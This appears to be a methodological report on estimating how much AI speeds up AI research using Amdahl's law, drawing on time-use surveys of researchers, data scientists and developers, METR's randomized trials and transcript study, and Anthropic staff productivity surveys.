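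Perry and colleagues also faced the privacy problem. They decided against video because it would intrude on people and leave more than 300 hours of tape to watch. AI removes the need for a person to watch the tape, but it does little to make video less intrusive. Their other precautions still seem sensible. They stored records under codes that only the researchers knew, and let people stop at any time, read the notes or ask the observer to leave something out. Nobody they approached for observation refused.

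### Recovering the time before AI

All of these instruments record how researchers spend their time now, while Amdahl's law in its standard form needs the share of time each task took before AI. Few people now work without AI. The 14 programmers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026) estimated that they did only 6.1 percent of their coding without it.

A laboratory could ask some researchers to give up AI for a few weeks, but METR (2026) had trouble even with a trial that barred AI only from randomly chosen tasks. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another admitted to withholding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Time shares from such a trial would leave out much of the work that AI speeds up most.

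Old records avoid this problem. Sergeyuk and colleagues' logs begin in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and a company may still have calendars, code histories and cluster records from that time. But research in 2022 may have needed a different mix of work than it does now.

It is also possible to work backwards from present shares. If *q* is an activity's share of time now and *s* is its task speedup, the activity would take *q* × *s* without AI, and dividing by the total for all activities gives its old share:

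*p* = *qs* / Σ(*qs*)

This fails if the mix of work has changed. The laboratory in the example spent half the week coding both before and after coding became four times faster, but the formula puts the old share at 2/(2 + 0.5) = 80 percent, because it calculates the share the new tasks would have taken at the old speed. Any error in *s* also enters the calculation twice, through the speedup and through the share.

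A laboratory without usable old records can start recording now and use this year as its baseline. If it also measures task speedups relative to this year, the result will be the speedup from future tools over present ones.

### Researcher hours and calendar time

A project's working hours leave out the calendar time that passes while nobody is working on it. Perry and colleagues found that the developments they tracked took about 2.5 times as long as the work on them. The rest of the time went to waiting, other projects, weekends and holidays. Most developers had two projects and switched to the other when one was stuck, so their days still looked full.

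With AI agents, this kind of switching has become routine. Eight of the 14 programmers in *ParallelPilot* usually ran three AI sessions at once. Some of METR's developers found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. Keeping two records avoids this problem. One shows the person's single main activity at each moment, and the other shows whether the project is moving forward or waiting for a person, an agent or a training run.

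The two records can give very different shares for the same activity. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. For six of them, the researcher works on it full time, at 45 hours a week, for a total of 270 hours. For the other four, the project can't continue until its training runs finish. The researcher spends 30 hours launching and checking the runs and the rest of those weeks on another project. The runs take 10 percent of the project's 300 researcher hours but 40 percent of its ten weeks.

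Now let AI speed up everything except the runs.

| Speedup of everything else | Researcher hours | Speedup in hours | Calendar weeks | Speedup in calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 300 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 165 | 1.82 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 84 | 3.57 | 5.2 | 1.92 |
| Without limit | 30 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

The speedup limit is 10 for researcher hours and 2.5 for calendar time, and different improvements raise each one. If an AI system takes over launching and checking the runs, the limit of 10 disappears, but the project still takes at least four weeks. Faster processors could cut those four weeks to two but might not save the researcher any time.

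Runs take up a larger share of a project's time as the work around them gets faster. In the table, their share rises from 40 to 77 percent when everything else is five times faster. The share is already this high in projects that AI agents carry out themselves. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), agents prepare data, train models and test them. On the part that uses problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, waiting and grading took 76 to 91 percent of the elapsed time in six attempts.

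Time shares from a survey or diary of researchers' work give the speedup in working hours, which helps show how many projects a laboratory can staff. This can differ from the speedup in calendar time, which determines how soon a result arrives and matters most when each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before. If a project that used to take a researcher 300 hours now takes 30, the researcher could in principle do ten projects in the same hours, but only if the laboratory has enough computing power to run the experiments for all ten.

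## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' time

No published study has measured how researchers at a leading AI company divide their working hours. The most direct evidence is a set of eight interviews from 2024, in which a few people gave rough time estimates for parts of their work. The other evidence covers data scientists, who train models but rarely invent new kinds of model, and software developers, who write and debug code but seldom wait for training runs. Estimating *p* for AI researchers therefore means combining these sources and guessing at what is missing.

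### Eight AI researchers in 2024

According to the full report on the interviews, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience, and who had worked on model architectures and training algorithms, on improving models after training, or on building large models. Of the eight who took part, three worked at large industry laboratories or had done so recently, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Four had experience developing language models at frontier companies or developing leading open-source models, though one of them evaluated finished models instead of training them. So perhaps half the group had jobs like those at a frontier company.

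Each interview lasted an hour. Participants spent 10 to 20 minutes describing a typical day and its main tasks, and the rest on predictions about automation and on tests for AI agents. Owen did not ask them to divide a week into percentages.

All eight participants described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, perhaps more than the hours spent on them would suggest, but their descriptions implied that this work gets little dedicated time. Seven mentioned studying other people's work, usually in a literature review early in a project. Six talked about communication, mostly meaning informal conversation with collaborators. Formal writing came up more as an afterthought, and one participant called writing the paper the easiest part. No participant said how many hours they spent on any of these activities.

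Three participants did put a number on part of their work. Two of them were responding to an example in which an AI agent replaces the attention mechanism in an existing model with sparse attention, retrains the model and reports its performance. Owen asked how much of their time they would save if AI could do tasks like this. One answered that "60% of my time would be automated", and the other put it at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Three days would be 5 percent of a three-month project with about 60 working days. An AI system that took over this work completely would speed up the first researcher by a factor of 2.5 (1/0.4) and the second by 1.05 (1/0.95).

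Owen counted five participants as broadly closer to the first answer and three as closer to the second. But the two researchers may not spend their time as differently as their answers suggest. The first had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, so the example happened to match their own project. The second found the example simple, worried more about wrong results that come without an error message, and thought writing the code oneself is part of original research. Someone with those views could spend most of the week on engineering and still expect AI to save only a few days. Both answers mix the time an activity takes with a guess about what AI could take over, but Amdahl's law requires separate estimates of the two.

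The third number is the share of coding time spent debugging. Most participants were reluctant to estimate it. The one who did said "probably like 70%", if debugging includes everything that happens after the code first fails to work. By that definition, a researcher who codes for half the week spends 35 percent of the week debugging and 15 percent writing first versions. A narrower definition would give a lower figure. Multiplying this 70 percent by the 60 percent above would be a mistake, because the two numbers come from different people and the 60 percent also includes running the experiments.

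In the shorter summary of the interviews, Owen writes that agents capable of the example tasks "might automate half of current researcher work hours". This is Owen's interpretation of what some participants said about their work. Nobody timed the work, so the estimate doesn't show that engineering fills half of a researcher's week. Owen calls all the estimates approximate and speculative.

Senior participants did less engineering than junior ones, but it was still a core part of their work. One participant said that people in AI who do no engineering almost always manage people who do. This complicates estimating the speedup for a whole company. When a manager spends an hour discussing someone's bug, a time study will count the hour as communication, even though faster debugging might have made the conversation unnecessary.

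The scale of the experiments matters at least as much. Of the participants who ran large experiments, one kept a spreadsheet with a timetable for each planned experiment and said that filling it in took up some of the working day. Another prepared and launched batches of runs and made sure that none failed midway because of an error or a cluster fault. A third described "babysitting training runs" as very labor-intensive. Frontier companies train larger models than universities do, so their researchers probably spend more of their time managing experiments, but there is no figure for how much. Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading companies, but about computing power rather than working hours.

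Owen's interviews took place in the summer of 2024, when participants still thought of AI mainly as a coding assistant. Their descriptions are therefore fairly close to the pre-AI shares of time that Amdahl's law requires, and closer than anything a researcher could report today.

### Data scientists and the time they spend on data

One of Owen's participants pointed out that none of the example tasks included creating and curating datasets, although this takes significant research effort. Older surveys of data scientists give the best coverage of this work.

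Between February 2010 and January 2011, Munson surveyed 57 practitioners for *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*. Each chose one system they had worked on and estimated the percentage of time they and their collaborators had spent on each of six steps, excluding computer time. The median estimates were 20 percent each for collecting data and preparing data, 14 percent for building the model, and 10 percent each for changing the data's representation, evaluating the model's performance and studying the finished model.

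These figures add up to only 84 percent because they are medians. If they are scaled up to total 100, model building takes 17 percent and the two data steps together take 48 percent. However, few projects divided their time the way the medians suggest. The longest and shortest steps were within 15 percentage points of each other in just four of the 57 answers. More often, one or two steps took up much of the project's time and another took 5 percent or less.

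The list of steps also left out work that AI researchers do a lot of. One respondent's percentages added up to only 27, because the rest of their time had gone to work such as planning the project, finding a good learning algorithm and publishing the results. Munson scaled this answer up to 100 like the others. Several respondents complained about missing steps, such as turning a research prototype into reliable software.

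Other surveys from the period gave broadly similar results. Munson reproduces one by the consulting firm Rexer Analytics, in which 265 data miners said they spent 36 percent of their time accessing and preparing data, 20 percent generating models, and 15 percent writing reports and presentations. In a 2003 poll by the website KDnuggets, nearly two thirds of 187 voters said that cleaning and preparing data took more than 60 percent of project time. This is well above Munson's figure, partly because Munson listed changes to the data's representation separately, while many people count them as preparation.

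Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, later asked a much larger group the same kind of question. Business Over Broadway's *How do Data Professionals Spend their Time on Data Science Projects?* summarizes the answers of more than 23,000 data professionals. They spent about 40 percent of their project time gathering and cleaning data, 20 percent building and selecting models, 11 percent finding and communicating insights, and 9 percent putting models into production. Research scientists, the job title closest to an AI researcher's, spent about 20 percent on cleaning alone, compared with 27 percent for data analysts.

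Data work took twice as long as model building for the 23,000 Kaggle users and almost three times as long for Munson's 57 volunteers. Because these results roughly agree, Munson's small sample probably wasn't far off for data scientists, but the figures may not apply to AI researchers. A data scientist at a bank gets a new, messy dataset with each project. The researcher testing sparse attention can train on the same text as everyone else in the company and may spend almost no time on data, while a colleague who assembles that text may do little else. Munson also sorted the papers from two leading conferences in 2009 by topic and found that researchers published far more on learning algorithms than on any other step. Paper counts don't measure hours, but they do show that researchers and practitioners had different priorities.

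Jobs with similar titles can differ just as much within one company. Kim and colleagues, in *Everything You Wanted to Know About Data Scientists in Software Teams*, asked data scientists at Microsoft how many hours they spent on each activity and grouped 532 of them by their answers. The 33 people they called "data shapers" look most like AI researchers. More than half had PhDs, they were more likely than the rest to know machine learning and optimization, and some worked on search ranking or speech. They spent 27 percent of their time preparing data and 26 percent analyzing it. The 24 "data analyzers" spent 49 percent of their time on analysis, and the 27 "platform builders" spent 49 percent building systems that collect data. If AI sped up only analysis, the ceiling on overall speedup would be 1.35 for the data shapers and almost 2 for the data analyzers.

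### What software developers' computers recorded

Engineering was a core part of the work for all of Owen's participants, and researchers have studied the working days of software developers in much more detail. The best measurements come from Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *The Work Life of Developers*. They installed a program on the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, for an average of 11 working days each. Every ten seconds, the program logged which application and window were in use. About once an hour, it also prompted the developers to report what they had been working on, which helped identify meetings and breaks away from the keyboard.

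| Activity | Share of recorded time |
|---|---|
| Reading, editing and navigating code | 21.0% |
| Using the debugger | 0.4% |
| Code review and version control | 2.0% |
| Email | 14.5% |
| Planned meetings | 6.5% |
| Informal meetings and conversation | 3.4% |
| Planning tasks and appointments | 4.8% |
| Reading and writing documents | 6.6% |
| Web browsing for work | 11.4% |
| Web browsing unrelated to work | 5.9% |
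| Remote connections to other computers, unclassified | 12.0% |
| Everything else | 11.4% |

Developers spend surprisingly little of the day coding, but the measured share probably misses some coding done over remote connections. When developers worked on another machine, Meyer and colleagues often couldn't tell what they were doing. Excluding browsing unrelated to work, coding and using the debugger together took 23 percent of the time if none of the remote work was coding and 35 percent if all of it was. This uncertainty would be more serious for AI researchers, who do much of their work on remote clusters.

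The 0.4 percent for the debugger is also a poor measure of debugging. The program recorded developers as coding when they tracked down a fault by reading the code or by adding lines that print intermediate values. Owen's participant, who put debugging at 70 percent of coding time, would have counted that work as debugging.

Developers probably spent more time in meetings than the table shows. They did not report every meeting, and Meyer and colleagues left unexplained time away from the computer out of the total. That could be a lot of time, because the developers' working days spanned an average of 8.4 hours but included only 4.3 hours of active typing and mouse use. The results also differed widely between companies. Two developers from the same company averaged less than a minute of email a day, while the other 18 averaged 74 minutes.

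*Today was a Good Day*, a much larger survey at Microsoft by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, gathered 5,971 responses from developers about how they had spent their workday. Thomas Zimmermann, who co-wrote the paper, gave the main numbers in a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast. Developers spent about half the day on development of some kind and the other half on things like meetings and email. They wrote code for 96 minutes on good days and 66 minutes on bad ones, which is 20 and 14 percent of an eight-hour day. These are the developers' own estimates, but they are not far from the 21 percent that Meyer, Barton and colleagues recorded.

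The most recent of these surveys is *Time Warp*, for which Microsoft invited 6,000 randomly chosen developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024. Of these, 484 (8 percent) completed it. They reported spending about 12 percent of their previous week on communication and meetings, 11 percent on coding new features, 9 percent on debugging, 6 percent on designing systems and 5 percent on code review. A company-wide security effort at Microsoft at the time may have reduced the hours they spent on ordinary development.

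These five figures are probably medians, because means for all 16 activities would add up to 100 percent and these figures leave a small gap. The five were the largest, so the other eleven took at most about 5 percent each, or 55 percent in total, just short of the remaining 57. The ratio of debugging to coding new features is more useful than the size of either figure. Debugging took almost as long as coding new features, or 45 percent of the two combined. That is lower than the 70 percent from Owen's participant, partly because the survey had separate categories for writing tests and restructuring old code.

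How software developers spend their time is only a rough guide to how people who build AI systems spend theirs. For *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, Wan, Xia and colleagues interviewed 14 people at three Chinese companies who had worked on both machine learning and other software, then surveyed 342 practitioners in 26 countries. Respondents said that machine learning projects need more preliminary experiments, take longer to design in detail, require more effort to collect test data, and are much harder to plan. So an AI researcher probably spends a larger share of their time on design, data and experiments than the developers in Meyer and colleagues' study, but Wan and colleagues did not measure how much larger.

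### How AI has changed the hours

Since 2025, a few studies have looked at how people spend their time once AI writes much of the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* compared screen recordings of developers working on tasks with and without access to AI. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them instead. Their screens were also idle slightly more often.

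An activity can take a smaller share of the time without taking fewer minutes. The tasks with AI took 34 percent longer in the raw comparison, or 19 percent longer after adjusting for their difficulty. If coding fell from 40 percent of the time to 30 percent while the whole task took 34 percent longer, coding would take 1.34 × 0.3 ≈ 0.4 of the original time, about as much as before. The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so these results are better evidence of which new activities appear than of how long they take now.

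*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports the hours people spent on a ten-day project that compared multiple-choice exam questions written by AI agents with existing ones. The total was about 80 hours. Defining the problem took 8 hours (10 percent), and designing the evaluation and analyzing the results took 12 (15 percent). Building and operating the software pipeline took 42 hours (52.5 percent), even though the agents wrote all the questions.

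Like AI research, this project had a hypothesis, a pipeline and a statistical comparison, but it differed in size. The hours are approximate, come from a single project, and describe work done with AI. If the agents sped up the pipeline work several times over, that work would have taken well over half of the project's time without them, and defining the problem would have taken a smaller share than 10 percent. Still, this is one of the few projects with an estimate of the time spent on the early thinking that Owen's participants described as quick.

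Employees at AI companies would be better subjects, but not every questionnaire can produce time shares. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents report how often they use Claude for eleven activities, such as debugging, testing and high-level design, on a scale from never to daily. They also rate how their time on those tasks has changed, from a "significant decrease" to a "significant increase". Someone who debugs with Claude every day might do so for ten minutes or for six hours. The answers can show where AI saves time, but not what fraction of the week each activity takes.

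METR came closer to collecting the inputs for Amdahl's law in its 2026 survey of technical workers, which asked how they divide their working time and how much they use AI for each activity. Asking everyone at one frontier company the same two questions would give much better estimates of current time shares than the older surveys do.

Surveys and interviews wouldn't show how researchers divided their time before AI. In a trial that METR found hard to run, 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, even for $50 an hour.

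### Ranges to use in a calculation

The table below lists figures relevant to how AI researchers spend their week. "Measured" means that software recorded the activity, "recalled" means that people estimated their own past hours, and "guessed" means that someone gave a number in conversation. The people measured were all software developers.

The ranges can't all hold for the same person. At the low ends, data work, planning, analysis, communication and writing up take 63 percent of the week. That leaves at most 37 percent for coding and debugging, even if the researcher spends no time reading or running experiments. A researcher who codes for half the week, as one estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic assumes, must spend much less time on something else than the people in these surveys did. That is most likely data work, since many researchers reuse existing datasets. Without data work,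 the other low ends add up to 43 percent, which leaves room for 50 percent coding.

The range for coding and debugging matters most, and it is very wide. If AI made both instant and sped up nothing else, the overall speedup would be 1.25 times at the low end of the range and 2.5 times at the high end. The high end comes from one person's answer about one kind of task, and it includes some time spent running experiments.

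| Activity | Share of working time | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging together | 20–60% | Low end recalled by developers; 23–35% measured for developers; high end guessed by one AI researcher | *Time Warp*; Meyer and colleagues; Owen |
| Debugging, as a share of the line above | 45–70% | Low end recalled by developers; high end guessed by one AI researcher | *Time Warp*; Owen |
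| Gathering and preparing data | 20–40% | Recalled by data scientists; could be near zero for researchers who reuse data | Munson; Business Over Broadway; Kim and colleagues |
| Planning and choosing hypotheses | About 10% | Recalled for one project with AI; AI researchers described it only as quick | *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*; Owen |
| Analyzing results | 10–26% | Recalled by data scientists | Munson; Kim and colleagues |
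| Meetings, email and conversation | 12–26% | Low end recalled by developers; high end measured for developers, and probably too low | *Time Warp*; Meyer and colleagues |
| Writing up and presenting | 11–15% | Recalled by data scientists; the low end includes some analysis | Business Over Broadway; Munson |
| Reading papers and other people's code | No data | Developers' web browsing for work measured at 12% | Meyer and colleagues |
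| Launching and monitoring runs | No data | AI researchers described it as a lot of work in large experiments | Owen |
| Waiting for runs | No data for people | Waiting and grading measured at 35–95% of elapsed time for AI agents | *VibeTraining-Bench* |

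## Estimating how much each activity speeds up

Applying Amdahl's law requires a task speedup for each activity as well as its share of time. Nobody can time the same piece of work both with and without AI. A researcher who has found a bug with AI can't find it again without AI, because they already know where it is. The time without AI therefore has to be estimated from similar tasks done without AI, records of the work, or the researcher's own impression. The resulting estimates range from a slowdown to a 13-fold speedup, partly because they cover different tasks, and nearly all of them are for coding.

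### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

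Because the programmers listed their tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Some earlier experiments instead counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise both without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. In METR's trial, programmers with access to AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, which would have looked like a large gain by the first measure.

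Tasks took 19 percent longer when programmers could use AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Experts in economics had predicted a 39 percent cut, and experts in machine learning 38 percent. The programmers' belief contradicted the hours they had themselves reported for each task.

Amdahl's law uses speedup ratios, so these percentage changes in time need converting. A 20 percent cut in time is a task speedup of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a 19 percent increase is a task speedup of 1/1.19 = 0.84.

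The slowdown probably had several causes. The programmers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and programmers said that AI did worse in large, complicated ones. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A researcher who writes a short program for a new experiment works in nearly the opposite conditions. METR considered its result consistent with a substantial speedup on small new projects.

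So 0.84 is the figure for one kind of programming with tools that are now long out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is more relevant today. They were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

### Why later trials became hard to run

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with the same basic design. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers relied on AI agents, and a growing share refused to do half their work without them. Those who took part often withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

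The measured speedup is too low if programmers leave the tasks AI shortens most out of a trial. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens seven of them to eight hours each and the other three to one hour each. All ten take 100 hours without AI and 59 with it, a task speedup of 1.69. If the programmer leaves out the three one-hour tasks, the measured speedup is 70/56 = 1.25.

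The table converts the results of both trials into task speedups, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trial and estimate | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, predicted by the programmers | −24% | 1.32 |
| Early 2025, believed afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Early 2025, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, programmers from the first trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
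| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both of the later intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. METR thinks the later figures are probably lower bounds and calls them very weak evidence of how much has changed. Based on conversations with the programmers, it thinks AI was probably helping them more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

Some programmers also said that the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. In that case, the times with and without AI are for different tasks, so their ratio isn't a task speedup, even if nobody withholds any tasks.

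METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning AI by person instead of by task would give people less reason to hold back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder, and a trial of the same size would be less able to detect an effect. METR could also give people a fixed set of tasks, though this would be less realistic. This last design has an advantage for Amdahl's law because a laboratory could draw the tasks from records of what its researchers did before AI, which is the work the formula covers.

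### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of every session, so a laboratory can study work that people have already done with AI and only has to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026.

The time savings factor for each person and day was the estimated time the work would have taken without AI, divided by the time spent with AI. The time with AI was the total length of the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, with each period counted once even if several sessions were open. For the time without AI, one language model summarized the transcript and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced software engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output. Failed and abandoned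 work counted as zero, and so did time spent setting up the agents. If someone typed messages in six periods (one hour) and GPT-5's estimate was five hours, the factor was 5.

The seven people's factors, from about 1.5 to 13, are only a soft upper bound on their gain in productivity, for several reasons.

GPT-5 probably overestimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI. METR compared its estimates with 34 made by people, and they were usually within a factor of two or three, but most were higher. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the person quit without complaining. Its estimates were also for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have finished sooner. When METR asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their day's work, all gave a lower number than the one estimated from their transcripts.

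Some of the work would not have happened without AI. METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for around 47 percent of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. Suppose that person used AI to do ten hours' worth of work in one hour, and the extra pull requests took 15 minutes of it. Counting only the work they would have done anyway, which was worth 5.3 hours and took 45 minutes, lowers the speedup factor from 10 to about 7. Cadillac tasks, which take a long time by hand but add little, can inflate the factor much more.

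The method for counting hours with AI errs in both directions. One short message counts as ten minutes, which may be too much. Half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing counts as zero, even though checking the code is part of the time a task takes with AI.

The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel can reduce the human time each task takes, and METR's first trial may have missed this because programmers were meant to do one task at a time. But the extra tasks people start because an agent is free may be less valuable.

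METR calls the bound soft because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI. Someone who gets an even larger speedup from a chatbot on non-coding work could gain more overall than their factor for Claude Code, though METR doubts this was true of its staff.

### Asking people how much faster they work

Surveys can cover many people and kinds of work at little cost, but respondents may not be typical. The 349 technical workers in METR's survey, whose median answer for speed was 3, were a convenience sample. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have thought more about AI than most people or hold stronger views on it.

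METR also asked one of its value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026, and 2.5 as a forecast for March 2027. The answer for March 2025 is close to the speedup that programmers in METR's first trial believed they had at about that time, but their measured task speedup was 0.84, which is a slowdown. The similarity is therefore no reason to trust the survey answer. The survey respondents may still have been right about themselves, since they did different work and were judging value rather than time.

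METR asked people what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI, and how many months it would have taken them to produce the same value without it. METR expected the answers to the two questions to be roughly reciprocal, but there was a noticeable gap.

METR looked closely at the seven respondents who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more because what they said about AI did not match its own sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although METR thought this increased the amount of output more than its quality. It had too little information to judge the other two.

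METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may do different work, or they may have given too much weight to the 2025 trial. METR leans weakly toward thinking that knowing about the trial made its employees' answers more accurate.

The error measured in the trial is a weak basis for correcting survey answers. The programmers believed their task speedup was 1.25 but achieved 0.84, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing METR's median speed answer by 1.5 would give 2, but the factor comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and nobody knows whether people make the same error now. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

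### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a survey of 16 technical staff. Their estimates of "productivity uplift" ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent. These are gains, so the mean corresponds to a multiplier of 2.52 and the median to a multiplier of 2. Because the sample is small, the 700 percent answer has a large effect on the mean, which would be about 115 percent without it.

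Anthropic chose the 16 respondents to include people in general research and infrastructure roles, and their estimates were lower than those in earlier surveys of its heaviest users. The card does not give the uplift question's wording, so the 2.52 could refer to time, output or value.

The same survey shows how much a question's wording can matter. Anthropic asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and five of the 16 respondents said it already could or probably would. Anthropic followed up with all five, and each either had been thinking of an easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. A question about "productivity uplift" is at least as easy to misread.

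Anthropic's figure of about 4 for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a geometric mean. The company later described a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, in which the median answer was also about 4. METR identifies the survey in the Mythos system card as a 130-person Slack poll, so the two figures almost certainly come from the same answers and should not count as separate evidence.

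In its later, more detailed description, Anthropic says employees compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This should exclude some of the tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick. But it doesn't hold the tasks within each project constant, so an employee who ran three times as many experiments on the same project could count them all as output. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

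The answers in these surveys are for a person's work as a whole, so none of them is a task speedup for a single activity. Using one as the speedup for coding counts the slower work twice. Suppose an employee reports that their work as a whole goes twice as fast. That answer already allows for the time spent in meetings and waiting. If somebody then enters 2 as the task speedup for coding, which took half the week, and 1 for everything else, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.33 instead of 2.

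A more useful questionnaire would ask, for each activity, about particular tasks the researcher did before AI, such as the last three bugs they fixed by hand, and how long each would take now. This may be easier than judging AI's effect in general, since the programmers in METR's trial could judge the lengths of tasks reasonably well. METR suggests surveying managers or staff who study productivity, who might be less biased than people judging their own work.

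### Averaging speedups within an activity

The tasks within an activity speed up by different amounts, and their average has to give the right total time. Suppose a researcher coded for 20 hours a week before using AI. AI makes half of that work ten times faster and does nothing for the other half. The work now takes 1 + 10 = 11 hours, so the task speedup for coding is 20/11 = 1.82. The ordinary average of 10 and 1, which is 5.5, is wrong because it implies that all the coding now takes 3.6 hours, when the half that AI doesn't help with still takes 10.

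The correct average is the harmonic one, as it is for whole activities in Amdahl's law:

*s* = 1 / Σ(*w*/*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the speedup on one kind of task and *w* is the fraction of the activity's hours that this kind of task took before AI. Counting tasks instead of hours gives the wrong weights. If nine one-hour tasks become ten times faster and one eleven-hour task doesn't speed up, AI has sped up 90 percent of the tasks, but the 20 hours of work now take 11.9 hours, a speedup of 1.68.

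Transcripts and current diaries record hours worked with AI, so the ordinary average is the right one for them, as it is for present time shares. In an example from METR's transcript study, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a speedup factor of 4 and four hours in meetings at a factor of 1. METR correctly averages these factors to 2.5, whereas a harmonic average would give 1.6.

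The average speedup across people depends on which kind of mean is used. Suppose two researchers each used to work 40 hours a week, and one is now twice as fast and the other eight times as fast. If each does only their old work, they need 20 + 5 = 25 hours instead of 80, a speedup of 3.2, which is the harmonic mean. If both keep working 40 hours, their combined output is five times as high, which is the ordinary mean, provided that the faster researcher has enough useful work to do. The geometric mean is 4. Anthropic gave an ordinary mean of 2.52 for Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean of 4 for Mythos Preview, so the two figures should not be read as a trend. The medians of 2 and 4 are easier to compare, but they come from differently chosen groups and possibly from different questions.

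### Tasks that people choose for AI

People use AI mostly for tasks where they expect it to help, so the speedup measured on those tasks is too high for the whole activity. METR's transcripts have this problem because they contain only work that somebody gave to Claude Code. The estimate from METR's second trial is too low because the trial lost many of the tasks that suited AI best. These opposite errors explain part of the gap between the trial's task speedup of about 1.2 at the end of 2025 and the transcripts' factors of up to 13 one month later.

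Suppose a researcher used to spend ten hours a week debugging. Four of those hours went to bugs with a clear error message, which the researcher now fixes eight times faster with AI. The other six went to bugs that produce no message, which the researcher still finds by hand. Measuring only the AI-assisted bugs would give a task speedup of 8, but debugging as a whole now takes 6.5 hours, a speedup of 1.54. If debugging used to take a quarter of the week, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.28 with a task speedup of 8, and 1.10 with 1.54.

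The correction requires one more number, the fraction *c* of the activity's hours before AI that went to the kinds of tasks people now give to AI. If AI speeds up those tasks by a factor of *s*, the whole activity speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*), which is Amdahl's law applied within the activity.

| Share of the activity's old hours that AI now helps with | Fivefold speedup on those tasks | Tenfold speedup | No time at all |
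|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |

If AI speeds up 50 percent of the work, the overall speedup is similar whether that part gets 5 or 10 times faster, but it rises considerably if the share grows from 50 to 75 percent. Existing surveys measure this share too coarsely. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked staff what percentage of their work had involved AI tools 12 months earlier and offered five bands, each 20 points wide. If that work gets five times faster, the band from 60 to 80 percent corresponds to overall speedups from 1.9 to 2.8.

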